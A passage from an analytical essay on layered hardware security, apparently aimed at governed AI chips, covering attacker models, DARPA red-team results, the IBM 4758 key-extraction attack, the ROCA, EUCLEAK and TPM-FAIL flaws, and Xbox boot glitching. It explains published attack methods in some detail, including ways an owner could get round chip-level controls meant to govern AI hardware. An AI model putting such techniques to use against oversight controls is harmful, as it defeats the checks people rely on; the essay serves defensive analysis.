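The faults in these experiments were accidental, and random inputs exposed them. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that the same mathematics applies to deliberate attacks. They treat probability as a strength of belief, which doesn't require repeated trials. Attackers are unsure about the system, and defenders are unsure what the attackers will try and when they will succeed. Security engineers often object that a deliberate attack can't be a matter of probability. Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers once said something similar about software, because a program with a bug fails every time the same conditions recur, but its owner still doesn't know which bugs remain or when those conditions will arise.

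They apply the Littlewood-Miller formula to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. Here θA(x) is the chance that detector A misses attack x. The best pair may not be the two detectors that perform best alone, because a slightly worse one may catch attacks that the other misses. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, since an overall average doesn't show which types each one tends to miss.

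In their example of the internet's thirteen root name servers, which direct traffic to the right addresses, the effort needed to attack all thirteen depends on the type of attack. Physically destroying them all would take nearly thirteen times the effort of destroying one. They write that guessing a separate password for each server also multiplies the effort by thirteen, although in the terms used for chip layers, this is adding thirteen equal efforts. If one flaw opened a back door in every server, attacking the other twelve would take almost no extra effort.

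### An attacker who chooses the hardest input

The formulas average over inputs as if nature drew them at random, but an attacker looks for the input that the defender handles worst. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the mix of attacks is under the attackers' control, and that for a one-off attack by a hostile government, statistical forecasting is close to impossible. This is a serious problem for the average, though less so for the idea of difficulty. The invented numbers can be reused for two layers, each with an average failure rate of 0.059, where the first has its weak spot in 10% of inputs:

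| Where the second layer is weak | Random input | Attacker picks one input for both layers | Attacker picks a different input for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10% of inputs | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equally weak everywhere | 0.0035 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A different 10% of inputs | 0.0011 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

If one input has to get past both layers, as it would with two separately designed checks on the same licence file, choosing different methods helps even more against an attacker than against random inputs. It cuts the risk from an attacker from 0.25 to 0.005, a factor of 50, compared with about 23 for random inputs.

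Knight and Leveson's experiment produced 90 pairs of one Virginia program and one Irvine program in which both had failed at least once. In 36 of those pairs, at least one input made both programs fail, and an attacker who found it could use it every time. A deliberate search might well have found more of these shared failures than the million random tests did.

The last column describes most chains of attacks on chips. An attacker who glitches a boot check and then cuts into an enclosure uses a different method on each layer, and can aim each method at that layer's weakest point. Having weak points in different places then doesn't reduce the attacker's chance of success, although the attacker still has to do both pieces of work. Against such an attacker, a layer with no weak point protects better than one with the same average strength and an obvious weak point.

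The models also work if x stands for the attacker instead of the input. Suppose 10% of teams can break any given layer half the time and the rest succeed 1% of the time. The chance that a random team breaks two layers is about 0.025, but a designer worried about a state attacker should plan for 0.25. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, an online post, argues that a capable enough attacker can get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort, so one very strong layer would be preferable. That follows if the layers all require the same skill, but it is less convincing if each requires its own specialists and equipment.

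All these figures are for a single attempt. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers AI systems that could make huge numbers of varied attempts, and the result again depends on whether a broken layer stays broken. Suppose each layer lets an attempt through with probability p = 0.02. If every attempt has to get through all the layers anew, one in 6.25 million defeats four layers. If broken layers stay broken, the expected number of failed attempts before n layers are defeated is n(1 − p)/p, which is only 196 for four layers. Lohn relies on detection to keep layers useful in the second case, but detection doesn't help against a chip's owner working in private.

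### DARPA's red teams

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested layered defences against people who were trying to break them. *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003) reports more than a dozen laboratory experiments from April 1999 onwards that used a red team, a group playing the attacker.

Johnson and Benzinger (2000), in *Layering Boundary Protections*, describe an experiment in which they built a system with a protected boundary and added defences to that boundary one layer at a time. The results tended to confirm that layers have a cumulative effect against outside attacks, but attackers often found ways to go around the layers or avoid them altogether. Johnson and Benzinger call the data "only a limited corroboration" of their hypothesis. A cumulative effect is also compatible with costs that only add, so the experiment does not support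 the claim that they multiply.

In another experiment, reported in *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary*, Kewley and Bouchard (2001) ran most attacks twice. In the first run, the system could prevent and detect attacks. In the second, it could also respond automatically while the attack was under way, which improved security. This kind of layer is closer to a tamper-responsive enclosure than to another passive barrier, and it works without a human defender nearby.

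Ray Parks, who took part in DARPA experiments, called defence in depth "an over-rated concept" in a mailing-list post that Newstrom (2002) quotes in *Thinking about Security rules*. Parks recalled that the red team got through several layers by attacking each in a different way, as in the last column of the table. He added that layered defences can be weaker than single ones, because developers and administrators neglect a protection when they think another layer provides it. Newstrom had seen the same effect in studies of alarm monitoring, where several people watching an item responded more slowly than one person did.

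These recollections include no figures and are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But neglect of this kind would give two layers a shared weakness even if their designs had nothing in common. Manufacturers can check for it by having testers attack each layer with the others switched off, as smart card laboratories already do with open samples.

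## IBM's 4758 coprocessor: a sealed enclosure bypassed through its command interface

DARPA's red teams often bypassed layers of defence. In 2001, University of Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton did the same with the IBM 4758, a $4,000 card widely used in banking that plugs into a computer and keeps cryptographic keys inside a sealed enclosure. Banks trusted it with some of their most sensitive keys, including those that turn an account number into the PIN for a cash machine. Bond and Clayton extracted such keys without opening the enclosure, by sending the card commands that its software accepted.

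### The protections and the attacks they had to stop

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, the website on which the two published their attack, explains how such enclosures developed. Early security modules were microprocessors in metal boxes that lost power, and with it their keys, when someone opened the lid. An attacker could drill through the lid instead, so manufacturers added light sensors and later set the electronics in epoxy resin. The resin made the device tamper-evident, but someone posing as a maintenance engineer could scrape it away with a knife in a few minutes and read keys off the wiring with a probe. IBM then embedded sensing wires in the resin, so that cutting it would erase the keys. The 4758 had a more elaborate version of this and several other protections:

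| Protection | Attack it had to stop |
|---|---|
| Membrane with four overlapping zig-zag conductors | Drilling, cutting or scraping through the enclosure |
| Temperature sensor | Chilling the memory below −20°C, so that it keeps its contents for minutes without power |
| Voltage sensor | Manipulating the power supply |
| Radiation sensor | Using X-rays to make the memory retain its contents |
| Aluminium shielding and a power filter | Working out keys from radio emissions or power use |
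| Automatic key erasure | Reading the keys after breaking in |
| Layered boot | Loading unauthorised code, or using one program to alter the code beneath it |

Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, who worked on the card, explain in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (2001) that the hardware erases the keys by itself because software would react too slowly to a break-in. The keys sit in memory that a circuit can wipe quickly by cutting the power and shorting the supply to ground. The card stores larger amounts of data in flash memory, which it might not have enough power left to erase, so it encrypts that data under a key that the erasure destroys.

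The card's secure boot begins with code in permanent memory. During start-up, one-way locks make parts of the memory read-only or hide them until the next reset, so a faulty application can't rewrite the operating system or read the firmware's secrets. The card also supports an early form of remote attestation. Each card generates its own initial secret, so an attacker who breaks one open learns nothing that would unlock the others.

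### What the certificate covered

The 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4, the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140-1 standard. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes how IBM got it validated. An independent laboratory could try any physical attack. No enclosure can detect a hole of every possible size, so IBM, the laboratory and the standards agency NIST negotiated a specification based on the best drilling techniques of the time. IBM also had to produce a mathematical model of the card's internal software and prove that it stayed secure. The documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages.

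But the standard did not require testers to attack the software as freely as they attacked the hardware. Smith and colleagues suggested adding this requirement at the highest level of the next version, two years before Bond and Clayton published. According to the University of Cambridge site, the hardware and firmware had reached Level 4 and the operating system Level 3, but nobody had certified the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the software that banks used. The CCA receives a bank's commands, such as a request to encrypt data or import a key. It was older than the 4758, and IBM supplied it free with the card.

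### How permitted commands released the keys

The CCA never releases a valuable key in readable form. It can send one to another bank, but only encrypted under an "exporter" key that both banks hold. The attackers made the card export its keys under an exporter key that they could work out. Clayton and Bond explain in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* how three weaknesses made this possible.

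The first weakness was in the procedure for sharing keys between banks. The sending bank splits the key into three parts and sends each by a separate courier, and three officers at the receiving bank enter one part each. No officer learns the whole key, but any of them can change it by a known amount by altering their own part. One corrupt officer can also have the card generate unknown parts to replace the other officers' parts, and then create thousands of related keys. The officer doesn't know any of these keys but does know the differences between them, so finding one reveals the rest.

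The second weakness was that the CCA did not limit how many keys a user could create. The attackers' search machine tried 33 million DES keys a second and would have needed about 35 years on average to find one particular key. If it compared each guess with 16,384 keys at once, it would find a match about every 37 hours on average.

Triple DES, which uses a key with two halves, protected valuable keys. If the halves are identical, two of the three encryption steps cancel out and only single DES remains. IBM therefore specified that the CCA must not export a triple-DES key under such a weak key. The third weakness was that the CCA let users swap halves between keys. The attackers could combine halves from two related weak keys into an exporter key that the CCA accepted as strong.

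The attackers needed two searches. The first found an ordinary data key, which gave them a known value for testing guesses in the second. The second found one of the weak exporter keys, from which they could calculate the rest. Each search took about 2^42 guesses on average, and these added up to about 2^43. A direct search for a triple-DES key would have had to cover 2^112 possibilities.

Bond's original scheme needed three visits to the card, with a week to a month of computing between them. Using related keys, the attackers could issue all the commands in one session and work out the values later. Clayton and Bond collected everything they needed in ten minutes, although on their website they allow about twenty minutes.

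### The cost of the attack and IBM's response

The search ran on a standard development board, list price $995, that the manufacturer donated. They ran the whole attack twice in 2001, against a 4758 in a simulated bank, and the searches took a total of about 27 hours in one run and 32 in the other. An ordinary PC would have needed about 20 days for each search, even with four times as many keys to match. Speed mattered because a bank might notice the session and investigate. Clayton told a reporter that a dishonest manager could start on a Monday and "be off to Bermuda by Wednesday afternoon", according to Finextra's *Students crack bank security systems*.

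The attacker had to be an insider with physical access to the card and permission to combine key parts. Bond and Clayton estimated that three or four people in a bank would have the necessary permissions, although an outsider might steal one of their passwords. The $995 also leaves out most of the identification cost. Bond had to find the weaknesses, and he and Clayton had to turn a theoretical attack into a working one, but they reported no figure for their time. Their reported figures are close to the exploitation cost for anyone following their published method.

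IBM replied that the attack would be infeasible in a realistic system, because a bank following standard practice would not let an insider run programs of their choice and take away the results. It advised customers to disable the command for importing key parts. It also pointed out that the attack did not affect the card's certificate, and Bond and Clayton agreed on the University of Cambridge site that they had not broken the hardware. They took IBM's answer to mean that banks must rely on the locks on the door of the room where the card is kept. It is reasonable to ask this of a bank, but Bond and Clayton had chosen to attack the card partly because banks audited access to its commands poorly.

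IBM had known about this type of attack for almost a year when the two went public in November 2001. In February 2002 it released a new version of the CCA. According to the University of Cambridge site, this version prevented whoever checked a completed key from modifying it, and stopped users from turning weak keys into apparently strong ones. While studying the attack, IBM also found a programming error that let the old CCA export a triple-DES key under a weak one, contrary to the specification. The attackers therefore need not have swapped any key halves.

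### Why the enclosure added nothing to the attacker's cost

An attacker could either break the enclosure or misuse the commands, and so needed only the cheaper method. Misusing the commands took $995 and one corrupt insider, and a second membrane or a better temperature sensor would not have changed that.

This kind of bypass is hard to rule out because a device needs some way to communicate with its users. The 4758 had to import keys, use them and let banks exchange them. Its enclosure kept out people who tried to reach the memory directly, but the attackers used the command interface that IBM had provided.

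The software layers did not stop the attackers either. Dyer and colleagues point out that an application can't be more secure than the operating system beneath it, or the operating system more secure than the hardware. But a secure lower layer does not make the application secure. The top layer, the CCA, managed the bank's keys, so an attacker who defeated it did not need to break the layers below. Layers of this kind do limit the damage. The attack did not expose the firmware's secrets, and IBM could still install a repaired CCA securely.

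Remote attestation would not have detected the attack, because the attackers changed neither the hardware nor the code. The card would have correctly reported that it was genuine, intact and running IBM's software.

A limit on key creation would have helped more than a stronger enclosure. If the attackers could have compared each guess with only 16 keys instead of 16,384, the average wait for a match would have been more than four years. Reducing the wait to 37 hours again would have taken 1,024 boards, costing about $1m. The limit would have multiplied the attack's equipment cost by about a thousand, but IBM would still have had to fix the flaws to prevent the attack.

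Finding every such flaw is difficult because each command may be harmless on its own. IBM (2025) lists 156 functions in the current CCA, which allow about 3.8 million sequences of three. Most of these would be meaningless, but each added step multiplies the number of combinations to check, which favours the attacker. Clayton and Bond noticed a second version of the key-swapping flaw, in a different command, only when they built the attack.

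The enclosures proposed for AI chips will also need interfaces for software updates, licences and data. IBM could argue that the bank would guard the room and watch its staff, but nobody would be watching the owner of a governed chip, who could try combinations of commands for months.

### The record since 2001

The physical protection has a much better record. Bond and Clayton knew of no physical attack on the 4758 in 2001, and no later break of its enclosure seems to be widely known. IBM has continued to develop the design, and several successors have reached Level 4 of the next standard, FIPS 140-2. The current model, the 4770, destroys its secrets and permanently stops working if it detects tampering, according to IBM's *4770 Data Sheet*.

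One of the 4770's certificates also covers more than the 4758's did. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists the software in three segments of the card, and in the 4758's design the third segment held the application. But the certificate is for a version that uses PKCS #11 as its command interface, so it doesn't cover the CCA.

These certificates have now reached the end of their term. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* says all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list on September 21, 2026, and that US federal agencies should not include products on that list in new purchases. The move reflects the standard's age and does not mean anyone has broken the card. It is unclear whether a replacement certificate for the 4770 is on the way. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy of NIST's September list of products under review, shows neither the 4770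 nor its predecessor, the 4769. But the copy omits 16 of the 201 entries, and NIST's *Modules In Process* page says listing is voluntary.

The lack of a public break is stronger evidence that attackers who publish have not broken the enclosure than that states have not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that academic researchers have broken it, and a 90% chance that they would have published if they had. The lack of a published break then lowers the chance that they have broken it to about 9%. If a state has the same 50% chance but would keep a break secret 95% of the time, the chance falls only to about 49%. The academic record is also weaker evidence if few researchers tried, and they had less reason to attack the enclosure when the command interface offered an easier way in.

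The certificates don't settle the question either. Level 4 certification shows that the enclosure withstood a laboratory's attacks under a negotiated specification. That is a demanding test for a commercial product, but it is weak evidence of resistance to a state's best equipment. NIST's entries for the 4769 and 4770 also list "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. That category includes techniques such as power analysis, so IBM's claim that its coprocessors resist them rests on evidence outside these certificates.

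IBM made a fairly modest claim for the 4758, describing it in a security policy as a device that keeps its secrets "despite most foreseeable physical or logical attack" (IBM, 2000). An AI chip would also be harder to enclose. The 4758 held a 99-megahertz processor, and Dyer and colleagues reported that even this was difficult to cool inside the sealed package.

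## Security chips from different brands with the same flaw

A designer who doesn't want to rely on one security chip could add a second from another company. The two chips are independent layers only if the companies didn't buy the same parts or make the same mistakes, and the designer can tell little about either from the brand names.

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) revealed a weakness, known as ROCA, in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated keys. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that Infineon's code for digital signatures leaked secrets through its timing. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) reported timing leaks in the signature code of trusted platform modules (TPMs) from both Intel and STMicroelectronics. TPMs are security chips or firmware that serve as a computer's root of trust.

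Many of the affected products had certificates under FIPS 140-2 or the Common Criteria, an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate products. Common Criteria assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7.

| | ROCA | EUCLEAK | TPM-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Estonian and Slovak identity cards, YubiKey 4 login tokens, Infineon TPMs in laptops | YubiKey 5 tokens, a Feitian smart card, very probably Infineon TPMs | Intel's firmware TPM, an STMicroelectronics TPM |
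| Cost of one key | At most $76 (1,024-bit) or about $40,000 (2,048-bit) in rented computing | About €10,000 of reusable equipment, minutes with the device and a day of computing | 3 minutes to 5 hours of measurements for Intel, 80 minutes for STMicroelectronics |
| Time undiscovered | About 5 years or more | About 14 years | Unknown |
| Certification | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations | STMicroelectronics: FIPS 140-2 Level 2 and Common Criteria EAL4+ |

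### One key-generation library under many names

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes has the private key. Most software picks the primes at random. This is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library built them with a formula, probably to save time:

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a known number, the product of the first 39 or more primes, and only k and a are secret. For a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of randomness.

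For example, if M were 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), an ordinary large prime divided by M could leave any of 48 remainders, but a prime built with the formula could leave only 12. The product of two such primes also leaves one of those 12, so a public key shows signs of how the library made it. A quarter of ordinary keys would leave one of the 12 by chance. With the real M for 512-bit keys, that chance is one in 2^154, and checking a key takes microseconds.

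To find the primes, the attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder of p when divided by M. A technique by the cryptographer Don Coppersmith can then find the rest of p if the attacker knows about half of its bits. M supplies more bits than the technique needs, so Nemec and colleagues replaced M with a smaller number that divides it, which left far fewer values to guess.

The flaw appeared under many brand names, and Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu all issued updates. More than half of the keys in a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens were vulnerable, as were those in 10 of 41 laptop models. CRoCS, the university laboratory that discovered the flaw, reported about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys in its *Public disclosure* and said that the true number could be a hundred to a thousand times higher.

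Some products with Infineon chips were safe because their makers had written their own key-generation code. Nemec and colleagues examined six payment cards with Infineon chips and found no sign of the flaw. A buyer had to know whose key-generation library each product ran to tell whether two products shared the flaw.

A sealed enclosure would not have helped, because the attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the chip. An attacker who worked out a TPM's private key could forge its attestations. Each machine had its own key, so the attacker had to pay to break each one separately. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most 17 days on 1,000 rented machines. The average cost is half the maximum, or about $20,000 per key, so forging attestations for 10,000 machines would have cost about $200m at 2017 prices. An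 attacker who already owned enough computers would have paid less than $5m for electricity, but the job would have taken about 700,000 core-years.

### A timing leak that about 80 evaluations missed

EUCLEAK concerned ECDSA, another signature method. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, called a nonce, and anyone who learns the nonce behind one signature can calculate the private key. Signing requires the nonce's inverse, which Infineon's library computed with a version of Euclid's algorithm whose steps take different amounts of time for different numbers. The library disguised the nonce by multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of its roughly four billion possible values.

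Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, measured the timing by holding a probe near the chip to pick up its electromagnetic emissions. A YubiKey doesn't let its owner choose or read the private key, so he bought a Feitian smart card to learn on, which had a similar Infineon chip and let him load his own keys. He worked on it for two years with long breaks, and had given up by the summer of 2023 before starting again in 2024. The attack worked on the Feitian card on March 21, 2024, and on a YubiKey on April 5.

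Because of the shared library, the Feitian card was a second vulnerable device and also one Roche could practise on. He used it much as smart card laboratories use open samples.

The German and Dutch authorities issued the certificates, but one laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all 80 evaluations, which makes it less surprising that they all missed the leak. If each evaluation had independently had a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been about 0.02%. Either the chance per evaluation was far lower, or the evaluations tended to miss the same things. The second explanation is plausible because the laboratory was checking closely related products and the Common Criteria let evaluators reuse earlier results. The evaluators had an advantage over Roche, who notes that they can read the library's source code.

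Infineon had a working fix by July 2024, but most devices already in use can't receive it. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* reports that the flaw also affected Yubico's YubiHSM 2, a device that protects keys on servers. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche got in touch, and newer YubiKeys resist the attack even though they still contain the Infineon chip. Roche says large card makers such as Thales and Idemia also usually write their own libraries.

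### The same mistake made separately

Intel and STMicroelectronics do not seem to have shared the code that leaked timing information in TPM-FAIL, but their TPMs had the same flaw. Both used a nonce for each signature and worked faster when the nonce began with zeros. On the STMicroelectronics chip, each extra leading zero saved a little time, which suggests that the code skipped zeros one bit at a time. Intel's timing changed in steps of four bits, which suggests that its code processed the nonce four bits at a time and skipped the leading blocks of zeros.

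An attacker can collect signatures, keep the fastest and infer that their nonces began with zeros. Each of these signatures reveals only a few bits, but lattice reduction, a mathematical method, can combine several dozen of them to find the key. For the STMicroelectronics chip, Moghimi and colleagues collected 40,000 signatures and needed only the fastest 35. They also recovered a key from an Intel TPM over a local network by timing about 45,000 attempts to connect to a server.

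Both companies should have known about the danger of timing attacks. The STMicroelectronics chip's certification requirements explicitly included resistance to them. Intel told the researchers that its TPM ran an outdated version of Intel's own cryptographic library, and earlier versions were already known to leak this way. Intel's code for a second signature method ran about 1.4 times faster, so Moghimi and colleagues inferred that it was a separate implementation, but it had the same kind of leak.

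The researchers also tested TPMs from two other companies. Nuvoton's took a constant time to produce ECDSA signatures. Infineon's signing time varied, but they found no way to exploit the variation. Five years later Roche listed the Infineon model they had tested among those that EUCLEAK affects, and the uneven timing they saw may well have had the same cause. If so, three of the four brands had an exploitable leak in their signature code, and a buyer who picked two of the four at random had an even chance that both would have one. Four brands are too few for a reliable rate, and exploiting Infineon's leak required a probe close to the chip. The result still fits the earlier finding that separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult parts of a problem.

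A shared component and a repeated mistake reduce the attacker's costs by different amounts. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that discovering the first break costs $20m for one layer and $30m for the other, or $50m in total. If both layers contain the same faulty library, the attacker pays for little more than one discovery, perhaps $20m. Roche needed just fifteen extra days for the YubiKey, which suggests how little the second discovery can add. If two companies have made the same mistake separately, the attacker still has to study the second product, but knows where to look and already has the tools. If this cuts the second cost from $30m to $10m, the total is $30m. Either way, the exploitation costs add up, because the attacker has to extract a key from each layer of every device.

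A buyer can find a shared library by asking for a list of parts, but that list would not have revealed that Intel and STMicroelectronics both skipped leading zeros. The best check for repeated mistakes is to test each company's product against every attack that has worked on the other's.

### Tracing shared parts through certificates

Companies rarely publish full lists of parts. Certification documents contain some of the same information, but they are long and unstructured. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), this makes it hard to tell which certified products a new flaw affects.

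In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used software to map the links between certified products. They searched the documents of 5,394 products with Common Criteria certificates for mentions of other certificates, and found 2,712. They labelled 400 of these mentions by hand and trained a classifier on half of those to tell whether a mention referred to a reused component or to an earlier version of the same product.

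About 62% of smart cards and similar devices reused something from another certified product, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. In November 2023, the ten most widely reused products, all chips, were used in 23% of the smart cards with valid certificates. The most widely reused chip in the all-time ranking was an Infineon model certified with the library that caused the ROCA vulnerability. Another 77 products depended on it directly or indirectly.

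Janovsky and colleagues checked by hand 245 of the links, in which one product mentions another, and found that in 69% of them one product contained the other. A serious flaw in a popular chip would therefore probably reach most of the products that cite it. The check left out the largest cluster, with 707 products, because it was too big.

Janovsky and colleagues also found that widely reused chips tend to have higher assurance levels, although the correlation is weak. A buyer who chooses the best-certified chip for each layer may therefore be slightly more likely to use the same chip twice. They see advantages in reuse, because a laboratory has evaluated the component separately and the documents make it easier to trace a flaw. These are good reasons to build one product from certified parts, but they don't make two products that share a part independent.

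A valid certificate may also exclude the component that contains the flaw. In July 2024, while Infineon was preparing its fix for EUCLEAK, the German authority issued a new certificate for one of the affected chip families. Roche notes that this certificate excluded all the cryptographic libraries.

### What a buyer of two roots of trust would have to compare

Certificates cover only some of the things that two chips can have in common. A fuller comparison would include at least six:

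| What to compare | How sharing it could defeat both layers | What to ask each supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit designs | The same faulty processor core or random-number generator is in both chips | Which circuits did you license, from whom and in which version? |
| Cryptographic libraries | One flaw exposes the keys of both, as with ROCA and EUCLEAK | Who wrote the code for key generation and signatures? |
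| Chip factory | One group of insiders could alter both chips or copy keys during production | Where do you make the chip, and who loads its keys? |
| Design tools | A faulty or corrupted tool could put the same weakness into both | Which tools did you use, and who compared the finished chip with the design? |
| Test laboratory | The same testers could miss the same flaw twice | Who tested the chip, and what did they leave out? |
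| Signing procedures | One stolen key or corrupt employee could approve malicious firmware for both | Who can sign firmware, and where do you keep the signing keys? |

Black Hat's *Remote Timing Attacks on TPMs, AKA TPM-Fail* (2020), the summary of a conference talk, describes TPMs as generally based on a coprocessor such as Arm's SecurCore. Roche identifies a SecurCore processor in one of Infineon's chip families. TPMs from different brands may therefore run on the same licensed core.

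Few buyers could find two suppliers who differ on every row. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and three firms dominate the market for design software. Two security blocks on the same piece of silicon come from the same factory. A separate security chip can come from a different factory, especially since it doesn't need the newest manufacturing process.

I would start with the libraries, because both Infineon flaws were in them and they are comparatively easy to change. The factory matters more if the likely attacker is a state that could infiltrate it or pressure its owner.

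Nemec and colleagues suggest going further by having two or more independent implementations generate each key together, so that one bad implementation can't make the key insecure on its own. But this requires changes to existing protocols, and some of the methods are very slow on small chips.

### One open design or two private ones

There is a good case for putting the effort into one design that anyone can inspect instead of two private ones, and ROCA supports it. Infineon's formula resembles a published method for generating primes on smart cards, but the library always used 65537 where the published method chose a value at random. A reader with the source code could have spotted the difference. But Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, and the researchers, who didn't have even that, had to infer the formula from statistical patterns in many keys.

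*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists "highly vetted, open-source" hardware designs for secure boot and tamper protection among the developments that trustworthy AI chips still need. Two open roots of trust already exist. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched with other partners in 2019, is a complete design for a security chip. Google announced in early 2025 that Nuvoton had begun making it commercially, first for Chromebooks. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that designers can build into a larger processor, including an AI chip. AMD planned to start adding it to its products in 2026. It is unclear how many devices contain either design, and neither has been in use for long, so the lack of a well-known break is weak evidence that they are secure.

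Whether one open chip is safer than two private ones depends on how closely the private chips' failures are linked. If an attacker has a 0.2 chance of breaking each private chip, as in the earlier examples, the chance of breaking both is 0.04 when they fail independently and 0.2 when they always fail together. The open chip is safer if the attacker's chance of breaking it is lower than the chance of breaking both private ones.

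Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that experts will examine it, or that manufacturers will adopt the fixes, as Intel's outdated library showed. Buyers also need to know that the chip matches the published design. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem. If everyone adopts the same design, a flaw in it will affect every product.

An open chip could still be one of two layers if the other is unrelated. OpenTitan and Caliptra would not be an ideal pair, because Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits, including parts of its random-number generator. A mistake in those parts of the generator could weaken the keys of both chips.

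## Xbox One: a layered console that held from 2013 to 2026

A games console must be secure against its own owner, as a governed AI chip would have to be. Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013 with a root of trust, secure boot and several isolated software layers on one custom chip. For more than twelve years, nobody publicly broke all of them. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which takes over the whole console if two glitches succeed during the same start-up.

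Manufacturers tend to sell consoles at a loss and earn their money from games, so piracy costs them a lot. Tony Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*, and explained the console's design publicly in 2019. Microsoft wanted defeating the protections to cost more than ten games, or about $600, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of one of Chen's talks.

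### How the Xbox 360 fell to a glitch

Chen's team could learn from the failures of the previous console, the Xbox 360. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, explains the failure that most clearly influenced the new design. The 360 checked its software at start-up by comparing a hash of the next piece of code with the expected value. Attackers slowed the processor and sent a pulse along its reset line during the comparison. The pulse was too short to restart the processor, but it made the two values appear to match, so the console ran the altered code. Small add-on circuits called modchips repeated the attack at every start-up.

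The attackers knew when to send the pulse because the processor put out status codes as it booted. Microsoft removed the wiring that carried the codes and moved the circuit that the attackers had used to slow the processor, but the attackers found ways around both changes. The attack stopped working only with the last version of the circuit board, in which Microsoft disabled the codes inside the chip, filtered the reset line, and added random delays and repeated checks to the boot code.

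Another attack on the 360 worked like the one on router PINs. The console checked a secret code one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte. Guessing a 16-byte code this way takes at most 4,096 tries instead of 2^128, and attackers could get past the check within a day.

### The Xbox One's layers

*Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) describes a design that trusts only the main chip and treats everything read from flash memory, the hard drive or even working memory as untrustworthy. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft did not plan for attacks on the silicon itself because it reasoned that altering circuits with 28-nanometre features would cost far more than a few games.

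A small security processor inside the main chip starts before anything else. Its first code sits in a boot ROM, a memory that the factory builds permanently into the silicon. This code checks and decrypts the next stage of the boot, which does the same for the one after it. Fuses record which versions are out of date, so an owner can't go back to an old version with a known flaw. Each key is available only at the stage that needs it. The design included a global key, but only the boot ROM could reach it.

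The Xbox 360's main processor could read important secrets, so anyone who took it over could read them too. On the Xbox One, Harrison and colleagues explain, the security processor handles all the secrets and keeps them from the rest of the chip. A hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems side by side and keeps them apart, puts games, system functions and hardware drivers in separate virtual machines. The chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a different key, so data from one is unreadable to another.

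These upper layers were also replaceable. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, describes a changing tree of keys, so breaking one version of the software doesn't let an attacker decrypt the next. In a Hacker News discussion of the talk, the commenter mike_hearn adds that Microsoft's servers can check whether a console has installed an update and refuse service to one that hasn't.

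In 2024, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, which broke one of the console's layers. It exploited an app from Microsoft's store to take control of the virtual machine that runs apps. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, it did not enable game piracy, because games run in a different virtual machine. The other layers thus contained the damage. Microsoft repaired the flaw and withdrew the app, as Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) records.

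### Two glitches in one boot

Microsoft could not patch the boot ROM, so its engineers kept it small and protected it heavily. It has only about 19 kilobytes of instructions, and mike_hearn writes that they contain no known bugs. An attacker would have to make correct code run incorrectly.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* explains how Gaasedelen did this by briefly cutting the chip's voltage. The boot ROM runs parts of its work in confined areas of memory, so that an attacker who hijacks one part can't reach the rest. His first glitch came while the chip was setting up these limits and made it skip the step that turns them on. The second came while the chip was copying the start of the next boot stage from flash memory. Gaasedelen had put his own data there, and the glitched copy left some of it where the processor keeps track of what to run next. The processor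 then jumped to his code, which could access memory freely because the limits were off.

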